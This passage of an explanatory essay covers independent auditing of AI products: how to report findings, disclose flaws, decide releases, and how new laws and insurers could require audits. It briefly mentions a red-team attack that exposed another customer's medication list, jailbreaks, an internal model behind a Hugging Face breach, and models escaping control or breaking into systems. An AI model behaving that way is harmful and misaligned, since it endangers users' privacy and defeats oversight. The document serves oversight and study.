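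The most restrictive term covers internal-only models. Transluce will have access to at least one, but the public will read only about models already released. The model that mainly drove the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype, so the public report could omit a similar danger entirely. OpenAI has agreed that the safety committee of its foundation's board will get the complete findings. This is a safeguard if the committee acts on them, but the public can't check whether it does.

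### How to write a finding

Audit reports can easily overstate the danger when they describe a fault, or the product's safety when they find none. METR avoided both in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February report. It wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and gave reasons that the company could answer one by one, such as that the staff survey had too few respondents and its questions were not detailed enough. Weak evidence of safety does not mean that the risk was high. In November, METR found that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk but had plausibly crossed its warning threshold. It put both parts of this finding in the first line of its summary because either part alone would badly mislead readers.

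Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising public reports around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluators verify or refute. Next to each verdict, auditors should state what they tested, what they had access to, how long they spent, how confident they are, what they left out and when the finding expires. Readers need these details to interpret a finding of "no serious faults found", which could follow two days of testing without the source code or six months with it.

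In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that conclusions about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, as new jailbreaks and models appear. Conclusions about logging and access controls last longer, and those about who makes decisions last longest. The paper puts the gap between major AI releases at roughly 110 days, so three could come out before a finding about behaviour with a one-year expiry date expires.

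The auditors of the pharmacy's assistant might conclude:

> The auditors spent 1,100 hours between February 1 and March 12 examining version 1.0 of the assistant, with the settings in Annex A. They read all of the chain's own code and could switch off the filters, but did not see the model's weights or training data. In 3,000 independent test orders, every refill matched its prescription, and the code reviewers found no way to bypass the program that compares the two. The auditors are 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 similar orders would go wrong. The assistant responded correctly in 993 of 1,000 conversations about dangerous combinations of medicines and never called one safe. This met the agreed standard of 990, but the true failure rate could be as high as 1.3%. It also responded correctly in all 300 conversations that mentioned suicide or an overdose, though a failure rate of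 up to 1% remains possible. The assistant did not meet the standard on privacy and misuse. On the sixth day of a ten-day test, one of four attackers read another customer's list of medicines. The chain has repaired the fault, and 40 further attempts at the same attack and variations of it failed, but the auditors have not repeated the full test. They did not examine the delivery service, the model developer's security, the long-term effect on pharmacists' skills, or conversations in languages other than English. The finding on refills expires after one year and the others after three months, or earlier if the chain makes a change listed in Annex B.

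It would be misleading for the chain to advertise that its assistant had passed an independent audit, or for a newspaper to report that the product on sale leaks medical records. The auditors neither recommend nor oppose the launch, because tests can measure a risk but can't determine how much risk customers should bear. Based on this report, the chain could reasonably launch the assistant without access to lists of medicines, and add that access once the assistant has withstood another ten days of attacks by four attackers.

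### Reporting a dangerous flaw

Some findings are too urgent to wait for the draft report. If a red-team member manages to order someone else's drugs in the second week, the auditors should tell the pharmacy chain's security team that day, through an encrypted channel, and explain how to reproduce the attack. Publishing the attack immediately would help thieves, but a company has less reason to fix a flaw it knows will stay secret.

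Security researchers usually give a software maker a deadline to fix a flaw before they publish its details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the update. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. Both may shorten the deadline if criminals are already using the flaw.

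A weakness in an AI model is harder to fix within such a deadline, because the developer can't correct one faulty line and retraining may take months. If the same jailbreak also works on other companies' models, the auditors need to warn those companies too. If the deadline passes without a fix, the auditors can publish what the flaw allows and how users can protect themselves, but keep the exact prompt secret. The pharmacy chain has a quicker remedy than most, because it can switch off refills while its pharmacists keep taking orders by phone.

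Auditors have the company's permission to attack its product, but an outsider who finds the same flaw may not have it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The developers' terms of service prohibited much of this research, so a researcher who jailbroke a model to study a threat to national security risked a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates had called for a safe harbour, a promise that a company won't punish testing done in good faith. Some companies may have changed their terms since the review.

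People who test ordinary software are better protected. Many companies offer safe harbours, and since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy does not stop private lawsuits or bind other countries. A useful safe harbour protects testers from both legal action and account suspension, and states what they must do in return, such as stopping once they have demonstrated the flaw. The pharmacy's safe harbour should cover reports of dangerous medical advice as well as break-ins, since a customer who reports a wrong dose may have had to push the assistant to get it.

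### Who can stop a release

In most companies, the managers who want to launch the product also decide whether it is ready. They know it best and can act fastest. Managers sometimes hold a product back. In a written question in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the MP David Reed referred to Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. But nothing prevents managers from reversing such a decision when a competitor launches first.

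A committee of directors who have no part in the launch is in a better position to refuse it. OpenAI stated in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to that committee, or raise concerns with it directly. Auditors can ask for records of past decisions to find out whether such a power is real. Gomez and colleagues propose that internal auditors, who report to the board instead of to managers, examine release gates (the approvals a product needs before launch) and the rules for overriding them. If managers have overridden the gate in six of the last ten releases, their promise to respect it in the next one deserves little trust.

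Regulators can keep an unapproved medicine or aircraft off the market, but their power over AI is less settled. The US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, three days after their release. Reed's question also mentioned proposals to let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI on safety grounds. The British minister replied that the AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. However, Ruberry (2026) had reported in September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Because the institute relies on developers to submit their models voluntarily, it can't require a test or delay a release.

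Outside auditors seldom have a veto, and there are good reasons not to give them one. They don't bear the cost of a delay, and an audit firm that could block a launch would come under much greater pressure to pass it. But Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. A company can give the findings more influence by requiring a named person to approve the launch in writing and to answer every failed claim. OpenAI did something similar for gpt-oss by publishing which of METR's recommendations it had applied and why. At the pharmacy chain, the chief pharmacist would be a good choice, because that person could lose a professional licence over a reckless approval.

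### Horizon and the dismissal of Second Sight

A company that controls an inquiry can also end it. From 1999 the British Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

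In 2012, under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to investigate the complaints. In its interim report of July 2013, Second Sight wrote that it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, but it also described two defects that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office presented the report as reassuring. The words "so far" were easy to leave out, but they mattered because Second Sight had examined only a few cases by then.

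As Second Sight reviewed more cases, it asked for the Post Office's prosecution files but never received all of them. In March 2015, shortly before Second Sight completed its final report, the Post Office ended the firm's contract and closed the independently chaired group that oversaw the complaints scheme. The Post Office rejected the firm's criticisms and continued to defend Horizon.

About 550 subpostmasters then sued. Unlike Second Sight, the court could order the Post Office to produce documents, and the evidence eventually included Fujitsu's log of known errors. In December 2019, more than four years after Second Sight's dismissal, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of convictions.

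MPs and journalists knew about the dismissal at once but lacked the evidence, so a right for auditors to disclose that a company ended the work early would have helped little here. A contract can deal with this by having a neutral lawyer keep a copy of the auditors' notes, drafts and unanswered requests for documents. If the company ends the audit without stating a cause, the lawyer sends everything to the regulator, or to a recipient both sides named at the start. The company could still dispute the findings, but the next investigators would not have to start again.

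### How the public reads audits and labels

Accountants have long used the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what an audit provides and what people think it provides. A financial auditor gives reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no major misstatement. Many investors take this to mean that the auditor has looked for every fraud and that the company is sound.

People misread official approval of medicines in the same way. In 2011 the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin published a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults, of whom 39% believed the government approved only "extremely effective" drugs and 25% believed it approved only drugs without serious side effects. In an experiment within the survey, participants chose between a drug known to prevent heart attacks and one known only to lower cholesterol. Among those given a short explanation of why the difference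 mattered, 71% chose the drug known to prevent heart attacks, compared with 59% of those given none.

A label can reassure people even if it guarantees nothing. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 52% of American internet users wrongly thought that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential, though the policy may say that the company shares it.

A lenient label can also attract untrustworthy companies. Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, found that websites with a TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, presumably because dubious sites had more to gain from the seal and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission found that TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the yearly checks it advertised.

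None of these studies tested how people read an AI audit, and customers may be more suspicious of a chatbot than of a medicine. But they are a good reason for the pharmacy chain not to put an "independently audited" badge in its app, since many customers would probably take it to mean that the assistant's advice is always safe. It would be better to show customers the result that matters most to them: "In outside tests, this assistant missed 7 of 1,000 dangerous combinations of medicines. Check with a pharmacist before you take a new one."

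## What laws require and when regulators can rely on an audit

METR's team works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and the pharmacy chain's auditors have only the rights their contract gives them. As of December 2026, most outside audits of AI products still depend on this kind of invitation or contract. Lawmakers have begun to require audits or regulate auditors, but most of the new rules take effect between 2027 and 2029.

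| Law | When it applies | Whom it covers | Outside check before release? | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 1, 2028 | Large developers of frontier AI | No, the audit is yearly | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Criteria due by January 1, 2028; register by January 1, 2029 | Auditors | No duty to have an audit | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
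| Virginia HB 797 | A study, due by November 1, 2026 | Nobody yet | No | None |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Their developers | Only under a voluntary code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Sellers of AI for uses such as hiring, credit and biometrics | For some | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
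| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most duties from December 11, 2027 | Makers of software and connected devices | For some | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### The yearly audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American state law to require AI developers to hire an outside auditor. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, notes that the frontier AI laws of California and New York contain no such requirement. The Act covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had revenues above $500 million the year before. From 2028, they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and have an outside auditor check every year whether they have done so.

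The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. The definition would not cover a model that gave thousands of pharmacy customers the wrong dose, one at a time.

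The yearly audit doesn't have to come before a release. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators took part, but the Act appears to let it report that none did. The auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, including its own framework, so a company that promises little in its framework may pass more easily than one that promises a lot.

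The company must show the auditors everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it may make them work on its premises and restrict their notes. The rules on independence are weaker than those on access. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, with no rotation or cooling-off period. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether Accenture, for example, could audit Anthropic while also being a major customer.

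The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditors' report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also get the redacted copy, and the company may still redact the report if they ask for access to it. They may therefore have to decide whether to sue without seeing the evidence the auditors relied on.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate an audit at their second assurance level would cost. A developer that skipped its first audit might therefore pay no more than the audit would have cost. The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

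Some duties start earlier. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Act's effective date as January 1, 2027, and from then on large developers will need to file a disclosure statement with the state. They will also share the cost of running the scheme, which gives the regulator funding that doesn't depend on the yearly budget.

### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

A California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also decide when to suspend them, for example for conflicts of interest or security lapses, and must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law expressly does not require anyone to hire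 one of these organizations. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a new state commission and two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a stricter one for advanced safety, but legislators dropped both ideas.

Under the companion law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law, starting in January 2029. They may not audit their own work, negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job there in the past 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor can write a lenient report and then immediately apply for a job at the company.

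AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access, but it requires them to list in their report any important gaps in their evidence or access. The company receives the report and does not have to publish it. Accountants who follow their own professional rules count as meeting the law's standards for independence and reports.

Registration fees could drive out small nonprofits. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the bill at $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover the lower figure and 50 firms registered, each would pay $100,000 a year.

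Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet agreed on such standards for AI. California's criteria are due on the day Illinois starts requiring audits, and California's register may open a year later. The first Illinois auditors will probably have to work out much of their method with the companies they audit.

Virginia hasn't gone beyond a study. In *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), the Virginia General Assembly asked a legislative commission to report by November 1 on whether the state should license AI verifiers. The original bill would have created the licence immediately, according to the Virginia Public Access Project (2026). Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed that bill as a broad, mandatory scheme without clear evidence that it would protect the public. "Mandatory" seems an exaggeration, since the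 bill's summary describes a licence for verifiers but no duty to hire one, though the demand for evidence is fair. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped with the Illinois and California bills, says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that it expects Virginia to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended.

### Checks before sale in the European Union

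The EU already requires developers to test the most powerful AI models, but lets them do the testing themselves. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by red teaming, and reduce any serious risks.

A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 also commits companies that sign it to having independent evaluators test new models. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially or operationally, and they need enough access, time and computing power for the work. The company sends their reports to the European Commission's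 AI Office with its own. The public gets summaries only where these help to assess or reduce the risks. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show another way that they comply with the Act.

An amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems (Cooley, 2026). The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Sellers must show before release that a system meets the rules, a procedure called conformity assessment. They will do this themselves for hiring and credit software. Government-approved outside organisations, known as notified bodies, will check some biometric systems and the AI in products that already need outside approval.

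The company chooses and pays its notified body, which must not have helped design the product. The body examines the technical documents and can ask for the training data. It may inspect the model itself only after trying every other reasonable way to check the product. Its report stays confidential.

The pharmacy chain could face such a check in Europe under an older law. Software that helps people decide on treatment often counts as a medical device, and most such software needs a notified body's approval before sale. The assistant's warnings about medicine combinations might well bring it under that law.

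The Cyber Resilience Act covers far more products, including most software and connected devices sold in the EU. It requires makers to design them securely and repair flaws. Makers of ordinary products, such as photo editors, assess themselves. Makers of password managers, browsers and operating systems may also assess themselves if they fully apply recognised European standards. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor. Firewalls and a few other products always need one. The assessor examines either the design documents and a sample of the product, or the maker's whole quality system. Customers see a CE mark and a declaration of conformity, but no audit report. Self-assessed products carry the same CE mark, so buyers can't tell from it alone whether an outsider examined the software.

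### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

The US government asks for access to AI models before release but does not require it. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 told several agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that developers may then give the government early access to the most capable models for up to 30 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that officials shelved an earlier draft, which asked for 90 days, after industry complaints.

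The order bans any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted by Tech Policy Press. Tech Policy Press also notes that the draft's 90 days would have ended when the developer gave the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. If the final order's 30 days work the same way, the government could test a version that changes before customers get it. These are government tests of hacking ability, and the order doesn't provide for a private auditor to examine anything else.

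The White House accord of September 29 does include private auditors. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
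2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both teams and from the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer is valuable because it brings the auditor's findings to directors who don't run the launch. But the accord, as Mascellino describes it, creates no legal duty, and Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sees it as industry self-regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

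According to Stan, in December the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews. They had also promised to hire their auditors by December 31, so they may choose the auditors before knowing what standards the auditors will apply. A company that broke its promise might conceivably face a claim that it had deceived the public, like the one against the privacy-seal company TRUSTe, but nobody has tested this in court.

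Congress could change both the federal and the state rules. Pillsbury (2026) reported in June on a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws. If a final version covered audits, the Illinois audit requirement could lapse before the first audit. The Illinois Act already lets a developer follow designated federal rules instead, provided they require equivalent outside audits.

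The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposal to require evaluation by the Commerce Department's AI testing centre before release. Under the proposal, the centre could not block a model, and a developer could release the model if the centre missed its deadline. The evaluation would be only as thorough as the centre's staffing allowed, and a government that disliked it could make it meaningless by cutting the centre's budget.

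### How compulsory audits have worked

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since 2023. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no limit on the differences between groups, so a tool can't fail the audit. The fine is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

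Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society checked the websites of 391 employers in early 2024 and found audit reports from only 18, or fewer than 5%. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because the law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer that has published nothing may not use such software, may have read the definition narrowly, or may be ignoring the law.

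The city relied mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had received two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same companies. The law did produce some audits, but the regulator didn't know which companies needed one and didn't look hard enough to find out.

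The EU's Digital Services Act leaves less room for such evasion. The European Commission names the platforms and search engines that must be audited, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company pays for a yearly audit of whether it meets its duties under the Act, such as assessing how its service could harm children or elections. Auditors have a right to access the company's data and premises. They may not sell the company other services related to the audit in the year before or after it, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The company must publish the report and explain how it will respond, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

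The platforms published their first reports in late 2024. Several received negative opinions, so paid auditors were willing to report failures, at least under public rules that required a negative opinion if the platform failed a single duty. But auditors had few agreed measures of a good risk assessment, and often started from benchmarks that the platforms supplied. Some gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were the duties of most interest to readers.

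The Commission's first fine under the law, €120 million for X in December 2025, came from an investigation it opened before any platform had published an audit. The audits may help the Commission decide what to investigate, but they haven't replaced its own investigators.

In the EU's red-team tests of banks, the regulator takes part from the start. Rules that took effect in January 2025 require selected financial firms to undergo one at least every three years. A test of this kind works as follows:

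1. The authority selects the bank and assigns a test manager. A few people at the bank plan the test and tell nobody else.
2. An outside firm studies which criminals or governments might attack the bank, and how. The authority approves the scope.
3. Red-teamers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, while its defenders think they are facing real intruders. The largest banks must hire outside testers.
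4. Attackers and defenders then go through the attacks together, and the bank writes a plan to repair the weaknesses.
5. The authority confirms in writing that the test met the rules, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept it.

The authority confirms that a serious test took place, which it knows because its own test manager followed the work, but it doesn't certify that the bank is secure. The bank pays for the test but can't quietly leave out its weakest system or stop the test early. The results stay secret because they would show attackers how to break in. The Bank of England, which runs a similar scheme, has published anonymous summaries of common weaknesses. Outsiders still can't check whether tested banks suffer fewer break-ins, so the evidence for these tests comes mostly from how they work rather than from measured results.

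This model would suit products that only a few companies make, such as frontier AI, because the regulator has to assign a test manager to each company. Assigning one to every employer in New York, for example, would be impractical.

### Protection from lawsuits

Legislators can also reward companies that volunteer for an audit. Under an early version of SB 813, in 2025, developers certified by a state-approved private body would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Fathom, which campaigns for a market of licensed testers, supported the idea.

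Supporters argue that legal protection gives companies a strong reason to be audited without forcing them. It would also let specialists set the standard of care in advance, instead of leaving a jury to decide it after an accident. A small company could learn what it has to do and plan for the cost, and certifiers could update their standards faster than a legislature can change the law.

Opponents point out that an injured customer could lose compensation because a firm the customer didn't choose had approved the product. Certifiers would also compete for clients, and the most lenient one would offer the same protection as the strictest. Protection could also weaken a company's reasons to fix what the certifier missed. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has a fault outside the audit's scope that would cause $1 million a year in injuries, and the repair costs $300,000. The repair saves the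 chain $700,000 in the first year if it has to pay for the injuries, but if its certificate blocks all lawsuits, the chain saves $300,000 by leaving the fault in place.

American medical device law shows that a manufacturer's protection from lawsuits can depend on how thoroughly its product was reviewed. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal approval protected the maker of a heart catheter from most lawsuits under state law. The government spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each device in that class. In 1996 the court had refused similar protection for a pacemaker cleared through a lighter review, which took about 20 hours on average. The comparison also weakens the case for the early version of SB 813, because a government agency did the 1,200-hour reviews and no private AI certifier yet has standards of comparable depth.

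California enacted a compromise that makes passing an audit under the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Failing to meet one of the standards doesn't by itself make a company liable. The pharmacy chain could tell a jury about its audit, and the injured customer's lawyer could reply that the auditors never tested conversations in Polish.

This seems the better rule until certifiers have a track record. It still gives careful companies some reward, and it leaves the chain a reason to repair faults outside the audit's scope. If the audit halved the chain's chance of losing in the example above, the chain would still expect to pay $500,000, which is more than the repair would cost. But an audit report that lists an unrepaired fault is strong evidence against the company, so some companies will ask for fewer written findings or avoid an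 audit. A legislature could reduce this problem by protecting a company only for faults that it disclosed and repaired within a fixed time.

### Insurance and public purchasing

An insurer can require an audit without a new law. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it had to pay when one exploded. More recently, after heavy losses from ransomware, insurers began requiring clients to protect their logins with a second step, such as a code sent to a phone.

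Insurers often rely on what clients say about their own security. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack on the company. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers found that this covered only a firewall and not the server that the attackers had entered. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An outside check before the policy began could have exposed the gap in time for the company to close it.

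Insurance works less well for very large harms. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million has little reason to pay for an audit of risks that could cost billions. Insurers can also exclude AI, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for leaving harm from generative AI out of general business policies. An exclusion may push some companies towards specialised cover that requires an audit, but others will go without insurance.

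Governments can require an audit before they buy a product. A company that wants to sell cloud services to US federal agencies usually has to go through the FedRAMP programme. An accredited outside assessor, normally paid by the company, tests the service's security, and officials read the results before they authorise its use. The programme has been slow and expensive, which favours large suppliers, but it lets the buyer see the detailed evidence and refuse the product. Illinois officials won't get either power from their state's audit law.

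A public health service could use the same method with the pharmacy chain's assistant. It could ask for the full audit report before signing a contract, and for the right to cancel if the chain changes the model without a new test. This would benefit other customers if the chain sold everyone the same version. The method wouldn't help much with a product that no government wants to buy.

### Conditions for relying on a private audit

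When a regulator accepts a private audit, it relies on the auditor's judgement instead of its own. How far it can rely on a pass depends on how often that auditor would pass an unsafe product. Suppose 20% of submitted products are unsafe, and two auditors each pass 95% of the safe ones. The strict auditor also passes 10% of the unsafe products, and the lenient one passes 60%. Then 2.6% of the products the strict auditor passes are unsafe, compared with 13.6% for the lenient one.

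The regulator can't easily tell the strict auditor from the lenient one by reading their reports. The strict auditor passes 78% of all products and the lenient one 88%, but a difference of that size could also arise if the lenient auditor's clients had better products. The regulator has to repeat some of the auditors' tests or plant faults for them to find, so it needs its own technical staff even if private firms do most of the work.

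The regulator also needs a penalty large enough to deter lenient verdicts. In the earlier example, a harsh report cost the pharmacy's auditors $100,000 in expected fees. If the regulator re-checks one audit in five and notices a lenient verdict half the time, it will catch 10% of such verdicts. The penalty must then exceed $1 million to outweigh the lost fees. A regulator that can't impose such a fine could re-check more audits, threaten to remove the auditor's licence, or take the choice of auditor away from the company, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

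Penalties and re-checks are of little use if auditors investigated the wrong question or the regulator never saw their findings. The other conditions are based on ways audits have failed, or could fail under the new laws.

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The regulator knows which companies and products need an audit | New York employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them |
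| The regulator sets or approves the scope and the pass mark | An Illinois developer can write a modest framework and comply with it |
| Auditors can get the evidence that could prove the claim false | Second Sight never received all of the Post Office's prosecution files |
| The company can't end the audit or choose among verdicts | The Post Office dismissed Second Sight before its final report |
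| The regulator can read the full report | Illinois officials may see only a redacted copy |
| The audited version is the one on sale | Huawei's reviewers could not match the source code to the equipment |
| The regulator can act on a bad result in time | Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model but not delay it |

The bank tests meet most of these conditions because the authority approves the scope and watches the work. The Illinois law meets few of them, although it gives auditors good access. Before the first audits begin in 2028, Illinois officials could improve this without a new law by publishing what they expect an audit to cover.

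A regulator can also rely on some findings in a report and not on others. It could accept the pharmacy auditors' finding on refills once its own engineer had rerun a sample of the test orders. The finding that the assistant resists attack is harder to re-check, so the regulator could ask for the attackers' records and hire a different team to attack the assistant for a week. It could then let the chain switch on the riskiest features only if the second team also fails to break the assistant.
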